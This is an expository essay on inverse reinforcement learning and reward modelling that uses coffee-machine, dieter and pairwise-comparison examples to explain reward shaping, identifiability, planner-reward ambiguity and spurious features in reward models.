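$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it is about to enter and pays back the potential of the state it is leaving. Over a whole path these terms cancel:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

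Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which all states have the same potential.

The logarithm solution is also a shaped version of the true reward, with each state's potential set to its (soft) value. Shaping can therefore turn a reward function that describes what someone wants into one that only describes what she tends to do.

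### The coffee machine

Suppose a woman has a coffee machine. When there is no coffee, she can wait or press the button, which makes a cup. When there is a cup, she can leave it or drink it, which takes her back to having no coffee. Her reward is 1 for drinking and 0 for everything else, and her discount factor is 0.9.

Now let Φ be 1 when there is a cup of coffee and 0 when there isn't.

| Situation | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
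|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Press | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| No coffee | Wait | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Coffee made | Drink | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Coffee made | Leave it | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |

The best policy under either reward is to press the button, drink the coffee and press again. If she starts without coffee, the policy's total value is also the same under both, about 4.7. But the shaped reward gives her 0.9 for pressing the button and nothing for drinking. Taken literally, it represents her as liking to press buttons and drinking the coffee so that she can press again.

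On a broken machine that makes nothing, no action earns anything under the original reward, so she has no reason to press, and the slightest effort would stop her. Under the shaped reward she still gets 0.9 for every press, so she presses forever, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which is more than she could get from the working machine. If an agent with the shaped reward were offered both machines, with the same reward for pressing either button, it would choose the broken one.

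The shaping term was correct for the old machine. The 0.9 for pressing represented the potential of the coffee that was about to appear, and it stayed in the reward function after the coffee stopped appearing. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes this as a general problem. A shaped reward on states and actions can stop being equivalent to the original reward when the same action leads to a different state.

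The failure disappears if the reward is defined on whole transitions, meaning the state, the action and the state that actually follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Pressing now earns 0.9 if a cup appears and 0 if nothing does. The shaping terms cancel along any path, whatever the machine does, so the shaped agent has no more reason to press the broken button than the original agent had. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) avoids the same problem by making the transition probabilities an input to the reward, so the shaping term changes when the machine breaks.

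But this shows only that shaping itself does no harm when applied to transitions. An observer who has only seen a working machine has never seen a press produce nothing. The data don't constrain the reward for that transition, so an algorithm could set it to 0, 0.9 or 100 and fit the record equally well.

### What Skalse and Abate prove

Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the usual models of behaviour. For Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy agents, the full policy determines the reward function on transitions except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other changes the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps the average reward for each action the same.

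For example, suppose the coffee machine fails once in every ten presses. The original reward gives 0 for each press, whether or not a cup appears. A second reward that gives 1 when a cup appears and −9 when it doesn't also averages 0 per press, so it predicts the same behaviour. If the machine starts failing half the time, the second reward's average falls to −4, and an agent with that reward stops pressing, while an agent with the original reward continues.

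An agent that always takes the best action reveals less about its preferences than one that sometimes makes mistakes. If the woman always chooses coffee when it is available, an observer learns nothing from those choices about whether she prefers tea to water. If she occasionally chooses one of the others by mistake, and chooses tea more often than water, the observer can infer that she prefers tea, provided the observer has the right model of her mistakes. Skalse and Abate show that the choices of a Boltzmann or maximum entropy agent determine how its reward ranks every policy in the environment where it acts, whereas the choices of an optimal agent almost never do.

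So the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the learned reward is used only in the environment it was learned in, as in route planning on roads that people already drive. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps in which a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Skalse and Abate show that when a learned reward is transferred to an environment whose transition probabilities differ at all from the old ones, none of the usual models can guarantee that it has the same best policies as the true reward. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Even when the change is tiny, the worst-case error is as large as their measure of distance between reward functions allows.

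The coffee example shows how a small change in the discount factor can change the best policy. Raising the potential of a made cup from 1 to 10 makes the shaped reward 9 for pressing, −9 for drinking and −1 for leaving the cup. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is still to press and drink. Below 0.8, the best policy is to make one cup and never drink it, because the reward for the next press is discounted too heavily to justify the −9. Raising the potential further moves this threshold arbitrarily close to 0.9.

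These are worst cases, and an algorithm may do much better if it has a good reason to rule out extreme reward functions. Fu and colleagues do this by making the reward depend only on the state. This rules out the 0.9 for pressing, since pressing is an action. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition, then a state-only reward that produces the right policy in that environment will produce the right policy under any transition probabilities. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a related condition on the transition probabilities.

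Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. An agent trained with an imitation method failed completely, but one retrained on the reward learned by Fu and colleagues' method developed a new crawling gait.

Whether it is reasonable to define reward only over states depends on the agent. A simulated ant rewarded for moving forward has no preference about how it moves its legs. Some people, however, grind coffee beans by hand because they enjoy grinding. If the states describe only beans and cups, a state-only reward can represent grinding only as a means. The modeller could add "grinding" as a state, but only if they thought to include it.

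### Watching the agent in many environments

Amin and Singh ask what an observer could learn about an agent's reward function by choosing the environments it acts in. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent acts optimally in every environment. They call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they produce the same best policies in every possible environment, and prove that this happens exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for the same four states express the same incentives on different scales.

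The rest of the ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square marked *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, that it passes on the way. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11, so *y* must have a reward of its own.

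If the observer can set up whatever transitions it likes, a short procedure determines the whole reward function as precisely as desired, except for its units. The observer first finds the best state by repeatedly letting the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, eliminating the rejected state each time. It finds the worst state in a similar way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best).

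One environment can contain many of these choices, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For a thousand states and a precision of one hundredth, fewer than thirty would be enough.

Real observers have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in the inferred reward for some square, so the experimenter could not reliably distinguish the large reward from the small ones.

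A variety of environments is needed even if the person is trying to help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a method in which a human and a machine act together, so that the human can deliberately show the machine what they want. It notes that what the human wants remains ambiguous, because the method considers only one environment.

Amin and Singh's guarantee also assumes that the agent has the same reward function in every environment and understands each environment immediately. But a mouse moved to a new maze has to learn where the walls are, and a woman who keeps pressing the button on a broken machine may not know that it is broken.

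### How economists met the same problem

Since the 1980s, economists have studied *dynamic discrete choice*, sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later options, such as when to sell a car and buy a new one. They usually want to predict how people would respond to a policy nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data show little about what a lower tax would do. Economists there estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used the estimates to simulate alternatives.

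The standard model in economics assumes that people choose optimally and that the reward for each action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where the person choosing sees ε but the economist does not. If ε follows a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of maximum causal entropy IRL.

The two fields interpret the formula differently. Someone who usually drinks coffee has tea today because she has a sore throat. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the sore throat is part of ε, and tea is the best choice given everything she knows. Bayesian IRL with the Boltzmann model would treat the same choice as a mistake. Both approaches can fit her choices equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that she made her unusual choices without a reason.

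Economists also found that choices alone don't determine the reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their $Q$ values, but not the values themselves. The coffee example has two situations with two actions each, so the choice frequencies provide only two independent numbers to determine the four in the reward function.

A common solution is to assume that the reward for one *anchor action* in each state is already known. If waiting and leaving the coffee are both assumed to have a reward of 0, only the original reward fits, because the shaped version gives −0.1 for leaving the coffee. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction that does this by setting the reward for giving up on a story to zero.

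Rawat and Rust warn that anchoring is "far from innocuous". Suppose the woman enjoys the smell of fresh coffee a little, so leaving a cup standing is worth 0.1 to her. Drinking is still worth 1 and pressing the button 0. If an economist assumes that leaving the cup is worth 0, the only reward function that fits her choices gives 0.9 for pressing and 0 for drinking. The mistake of 0.1 has moved all the value of the drink to the button, and her behaviour with this machine would not reveal the error.

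Some predictions hold despite this ambiguity. If somebody offers the woman an extra reward of 0.5 for each cup she drinks, adding 0.5 to drinking gives the same best policy under the original and the shaped reward, since the shaping terms still cancel. But the two rewards can lead to different predictions about what she would do with a machine that works differently. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies classes of predictions that are safe even when the reward is uncertain. An economist may therefore predict the effect of a subsidy correctly while being wrong about what people value.

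### Telling ends from means

Potential shaping can move reward from an end to the steps that lead to it. When an action reliably leads to something the agent wants, a reward function can assign reward to the action, to the outcome, or split it between them, and an observer who sees only that environment can't tell which is right without further assumptions. If the woman's motivating reason for pressing the button is that it will make coffee, a shaped reward function that rewards the press itself can predict every press but misidentify her reason. Raters who compare AI responses can create a similar problem when they favour a feature only because of what it usually leads to.

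The best evidence comes from stopping the action from producing the outcome. If the woman learns that the machine is broken and stops pressing, she was probably pressing for the coffee. If she carries on, she may enjoy pressing or do it out of habit, and an observer who assumes optimal behaviour would mistake the habit for enjoyment.

Each such test settles only one link. Drinking coffee may also be a means of staying awake, and it would help to give her decaf that tastes the same and tell her about the switch. With enough environments, Amin and Singh's procedure could settle every link between the states the observer has listed. But if being awake isn't on the list, the observer will assign its reward to the coffee, just as the weight for children went to the school sign, and will mistake a means for an end.

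## Separating what an agent wants from how it decides

To explain a person's behaviour, an observer has to work out both the person's rewards and the rule that turns them into behaviour. Suppose a woman on a diet eats a slice of cake every night. She may want the cake more than she wants to lose weight, or she may want to lose weight more and keep giving in. Each explanation combines a claim about what she wants with a claim about how well she acts on it, and an observer who can adjust both claims can explain almost any behaviour.

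### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a *planner* as a function $p$ that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner represents all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function $R$ fit a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

They assume that the observer already knows the woman's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she will never meet. The observer can therefore predict her perfectly and only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

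Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The dieter's reward function could therefore favour cake, thinness or stamp collecting. Conversely, any planner that can produce her policy does so for some reward function.

Amin and Singh's remedy of watching the agent in more environments doesn't help here, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. The observer can predict her behaviour perfectly and still not know which preferences to attribute to her.

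### Three ways to misread a dieter

Suppose the woman orders salad at lunch and eats cake at night. A sensible explanation is that she enjoys cake, cares more about losing weight, and overvalues immediate pleasures. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that fit her behaviour equally well. Anyone can build them from her policy alone.

The first pair combines a reward of zero for everything with an *indifferent* planner, which returns π for every reward function.

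The second uses a *greedy* planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward:

$$p_g(R)(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a).$$

Let $R_\pi(s,a)$ be 1 if $a$ is what she does in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Then the action with the highest reward in each state is the one she takes, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$.

For the third, define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. The negative of the greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. If it receives $-R_\pi$, the two minus signs cancel:

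$$(-p_g)(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi .$$

| Planner | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing, and eats cake anyway |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | She wants exactly what she does, at every moment |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | She always does the thing she most dislikes |

All three pairs predict the same meals, but an assistant that tried to maximise her reward would act differently under each. With the first reward function it would have no reason to do anything, with the second it would encourage the cake, and with the third it would try to stop her eating both the cake and the salad.

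The double negation also works on the sensible explanation, because if $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$. In the reversed version, the woman dislikes cake and wants to gain weight, but her planner selects actions that lead to the opposite of what she wants.

### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant's *regret* is the value it loses by following its policy instead of the best one for the woman's true reward function:

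$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R .$$

Here π is the assistant's policy, $V^\pi_R$ is the value of that policy under $R$, and $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the assistant follows,

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

So if the assistant knows nothing about the planner, its policy will fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function. The largest possible shortfall, $G$, is the gap between the best and worst policies under some reward function $R$. A policy that falls $x$ short of the best under $R$ falls $G - x$ short under $-R$, because negating the reward reverses the ranking. Either $x$ or $G - x$ must be at least $G/2$.

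For example, an assistant that can order up to ten cakes a week, but doesn't know whether the woman wants ten or none, might order five. If every cake matters equally, its error is half the largest possible error in either case.

A referee for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) wrote that this result was not really new, and that the paper should emphasize its argument about simplicity more.

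### Why a preference for simple explanations may not help

Scientists often find that many theories fit their data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't eliminate the three degenerate pairs, even though the pairs look contrived. They measure an object's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

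Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The shortest program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A degenerate pair needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines, such as "return this policy whatever the reward". So for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

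where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is a constant. If the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour takes a million bits and $c$ is 200, no other explanation can be more than 200 bits shorter than the one on which she wants nothing.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair needs pages of code. The complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner or negating a reward function take little code. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable", and they call these results semi-formal.

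They also need to show that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They offer this only as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments:

- A sensible pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
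- People's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person after hearing an argument. Choosing one sensible pair therefore takes information that isn't in the behaviour.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a long time without finding one.

The whole argument depends on this conjecture. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. If the sensible pair were just 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would be about a million times as probable as each of them, so a degenerate pair within 200 bits of the minimum could still be too improbable to compete. The NIPS referee made a related objection to the submitted version, arguing that the number of pairs within a given distance of the simplest grows exponentially with that distance, so the result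 means little without an upper limit on the constant. The referee expected the central claim to hold but wanted more rigorous support, and found the reply about the complexity of biases convincing.

The sensible pair is surely complex, but so is the brain that produces the behaviour, so the pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate everything the dieter does. Ruling this out would require showing that no short program can extract her biases from her behaviour. The long record of failure to find such a program is rather weak evidence that none exists.

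The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it differs from the sensible pair only by a double negation. That adds a few bits at most, and in some languages the reversed pair could be shorter. A physicist can ignore a theory with a superfluous double negation, because it makes the same predictions. But an assistant uses the reward function without the planner, so a reversed sign would make it work against the woman.

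Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it should allow mixtures, such as a woman who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

### What the missing assumptions are

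Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that don't follow from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

The theorem shows that behaviour isn't enough, and the reversed pair makes a good case that simplicity isn't enough either. But "normative" covers two kinds of assumption. Some are general factual claims about people, for example that hardly anyone consistently does what they most dislike. A psychologist could have evidence for that, even if no record of the dieter's meals would confirm it. Others are decisions about what to count as a mistake. At breakfast the dieter wants to lose weight, and at night she wants cake. Someone who puts the first desire in the reward function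 and treats the second as a defect of the planner has chosen to favour the first.

This second kind of decision can exclude her motivating reasons from the model. If the modeller treats all of her evening behaviour as a failure of self-control, the reward function will include her weight but not the taste of the cake. It may be a good guide to what she values on reflection, but it will omit her reason for eating the cake.

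### Modelling particular biases

One reply is to build people's known biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and its tendency to give in to temptation. It models temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at a delay of $d$ counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its face value. If $k = 1$ and delays are measured in days, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

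Suppose a slice of cake gives the dieter pleasure worth 3 tonight and does her harm worth 5 tomorrow. With $k$ at 1, the cake is worth 3 − 5/2 = 0.5 to her this evening, so she eats it. A week earlier it was worth 3/8 − 5/9, or about −0.18, so she planned not to eat it. An algorithm that ignored discounting would infer from her evening choices that the pleasure outweighs the harm.

Evans and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. She is *naive*, meaning she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth is *sophisticated*, so she foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm infers that Alice values the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in to the doughnuts on the way. If a noodle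 shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

In another test, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Among 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is compatible with an even split, so it shows only that people don't simply count choices. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard of accuracy, and they say future work needs alternatives.

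The method gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by considering only a small family of planners that includes no anti-greedy planner. It can go wrong when the true explanation lies outside that family. If the dieter eats cake because her grandmother bakes it and a refusal would hurt her grandmother, an algorithm whose model includes only taste, weight, false beliefs and temptation will have to attribute her behaviour to one of those or to noise.

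### Learning the planner from examples

Researchers can also try to learn how people decide by watching them pursue goals the researchers already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict behaviour from known reward functions. They then searched for the reward function that would make the network predict newly observed behaviour. The method works only in small environments with a limited number of states.

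Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The behaviour can include gestures, or actions that fail completely, as long as it tends to differ from one goal to another. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the method makes the best possible estimate given enough data. In experiments, it came close to the maximum score on Shah's benchmark and also worked on simulated robot tasks.

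The main condition is that people must behave the same way in training and in use, which is a strong condition when the aim is to learn a person's values. Researchers can know the reward in a task they have set, such as moving a block to a target, but not in the dieter's evenings at home. They could pay volunteers to avoid sweets for an hour and learn how often people give in, but they would have to assume that the dieter resists cake in her kitchen much as volunteers resist it in a laboratory. They would also have to assume that the volunteers' goals match the labels. If some volunteers care more about finishing early than about the payment, the network will learn to treat impatience as a sign of the goal the researchers wrote down.

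Ordinary social judgement is another source of assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since their theorem applies to humans too, they conclude that people must share assumptions beyond favouring simple explanations. An algorithm could try to learn these assumptions from people's judgements.

Agreement is useful evidence, but people may agree for the wrong reason. The dieter's family may all think she should lose weight, and so say that she "really" wants to. That would be a judgement about her normative reasons, and an algorithm trained on it could attribute to her a motive she doesn't have.

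### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Any practical method will use a planner that is only approximately right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the standard models are robust to. They first asked whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one.

A method that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model, which assumes that better actions are more likely, tolerates frequent mistakes if they are scattered across different actions. It still gives the right best policies as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. But if a dieter eats cake nearly every night when skipping it would be best by her own standards, the method will infer that eating it is best.

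An observer using the Boltzmann model can recover the full ranking of policies only if the model is correct about everything except how reliably the agent picks better options. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes, none of the standard models can guarantee that even the best policies are identified correctly.

These results count any difference in the best policies as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between reward functions, from 0 if they rank all policies the same way to 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor by any amount, however small, or slightly wrong about how the environment works, no method based on the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. Skalse and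 Abate had presumed in 2023 that a small error in the discount factor would produce a similar, if not identical, reward function.

For the discount factor, the failure comes from potential shaping, as with the coffee machine. Terms that cancel out at one discount factor leave a remainder at another, and the remainder can be large. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could remove some of these failures, but the agent's true reward function has to satisfy the restriction.

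They also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from a limited sample. These errors can make the inferred reward function almost the opposite of the true one. Suppose the dieter hardly cares which of two yoghurts she eats, and chooses strawberry 50.1% of the time. If the observer estimates 49.9%, the inferred preference is reversed. The distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts this as the largest possible error even though the choice barely matters to her. The result is therefore less alarming than it sounds for strong preferences, at least in simple choices like this one.

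Skalse and Abate recommend caution in using IRL to learn people's values and suggest combining it with other data. They leave open whether models with hyperbolic discounting are equally sensitive. This matters for Evans and colleagues' approach because estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

### Agents who are still learning

All these methods treat the person's policy as fixed. But someone who has just signed up to a film service may not yet know which films they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

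The paper considers two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner may start badly, but its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann* learner is more likely to choose options it estimates to be better, and those estimates gradually become accurate.

| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open, conjectured possible |
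| The probabilities of a Boltzmann agent with the same reward | Impossible | Open, conjectured possible |
| The size of each reward | Impossible | Possible |

If the viewer is a no-regret learner, the observer can find the best action by predicting that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. If the situation stays the same after each choice, the observer's total loss is at most the viewer's plus 1. But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn more than the best action. A viewer who watches a thriller every night might like only thrillers or like every genre equally. Neither kind of viewer loses anything by always choosing thrillers, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

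A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it still sometimes chooses the other options. Suppose a viewer ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. If β is 1 and the rewards add up to zero, taking logarithms gives rewards of about 0.83 for thrillers, 0.14 for comedies and −0.96 for westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such estimates become accurate as the learner improves, provided it never comes close to abandoning any option. They also extend the result to choices that affect later situations.

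The observer must know β and be right that the viewer chooses this way, so the positive result also depends on an assumption about the planner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

An agent's reasons are also harder to infer while it is still learning what it likes. Someone might watch a western out of curiosity, to find out whether they like westerns. An algorithm that treats every choice as a sign of enjoyment will wrongly infer that they watched it because they enjoy westerns. Treating early choices as errors is also a mistake, because the person had a good reason to watch.

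### Evidence from inside the agent

The online post *Learning human preferences* calls an observer's knowledge *black-box* if the observer knows only the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to observers with only black-box knowledge. It doesn't cover evidence about how the agent reaches its decisions, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such evidence would help.

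Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her reward function for this hand would be exactly opposite in the two cases, but she calls in both. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

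Separating what Alice wants from how she decides is easy if she is a computer program whose variables have descriptive, accurate names. A brain has no such labels, so researchers who find a signal that rises before a dieter eats cake must still work out whether it reflects desire, habit or guilt. They can test their interpretation, for instance by checking whether the signal falls when she is full, but every test relies on general assumptions about how minds work.

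What people say about themselves needs interpretation too. When the dieter says "I wish I didn't eat so much cake", her saying it is part of her policy, and the indifferent planner produces it along with the rest of her behaviour. The statement is evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. These assumptions are reasonable for most people most of the time, and anyone who accepts them can rule out the idea that she wants nothing.

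Psychological evidence can therefore get around the theorem, with assumptions that are mostly factual and testable. It could show that the dieter eats the cake for its taste and that at breakfast she sincerely wishes she hadn't. An observer would then know why she ate it, but would still have to decide whether to help her stop.

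## What a reward model learns from pairwise choices

Reward modelling also needs an assumption about how what people want affects what they choose. Developers typically assume that a rater comparing two responses to a prompt values each to some degree and usually picks the one they value more. The observed agent is the rater, not the AI system that developers later train on the rater's choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

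The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If a reward model gives responses A and B to a prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The function σ is the *logistic function*. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1.

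For each pair in the training data, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so we can't tell from the choices whether the rater liked both responses or thought both were terrible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that potential shaping reduces to this kind of shift when the AI system gives a single response and the episode ends. Reward therefore can't move from a later step to an earlier one, the way it moved from the coffee to the button, but it can still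 move between features of the same response.

The size of the score difference between two options depends on how consistently raters choose one over the other. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the best-fitting difference is 1. The difference is the same whether every rater slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by mistake, or 73% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

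The data don't include the reason for a choice. A typical record contains the prompt, the two responses and the rater's pick, and it looks the same whether the rater wanted accuracy, politeness or brevity. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions of reward into a single number.

### When the correct answer is always longer

Suppose a reward model scores each response in a pair as a weighted sum of two features, correctness and length. Correctness is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the response is the longer one in the pair and 0 otherwise. In every training pair, one response is both correct and longer, and raters pick it 73% of the time.

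| Weights (correctness, length) | Long correct answer against short wrong one | Short correct answer against long wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |

The percentages are the predicted chances that a rater picks the correct answer. All three sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, as does any other pair that adds up to 1, such as 3 for correctness and −2 for length. Collecting another million pairs of the same kind, or testing the model on pairs held back from the same collection, wouldn't distinguish between these weights, because the correct answer is longer in those pairs too.

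Developers often add a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is on the squares of the weights, and the two weights must add up to 1, it is smallest when both are 0.5. The model would then weight correctness and length equally because of the penalty, whatever the raters had in mind.

Real data are usually less extreme, but a few exceptions may not be enough to show which feature the raters care about. Say they care only about correctness, and the correct answer is shorter in 5% of pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by length will match the raters' choices about 71% of the time, against 73% for one that scores them only by correctness. With enough data the difference is detectable, but a developer who saw only the length model's accuracy would have little reason to suspect that it had learned the wrong feature.

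*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes an experiment that created this problem deliberately. The training data linked the phrase "Yes, you are right" with correct answers, and the test data weakened that link to different degrees. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

### Robots and a known reward

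Nobody can be sure which features human raters responded to. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by replacing the raters with a program. The program compared clips of simulated robots using each task's built-in reward function, so the researchers knew the basis for every choice.

The robots had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers added different amounts of random movement to a competent robot to produce clips of varying quality. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons for each task, then trained a new robot to maximise the learned reward.

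| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

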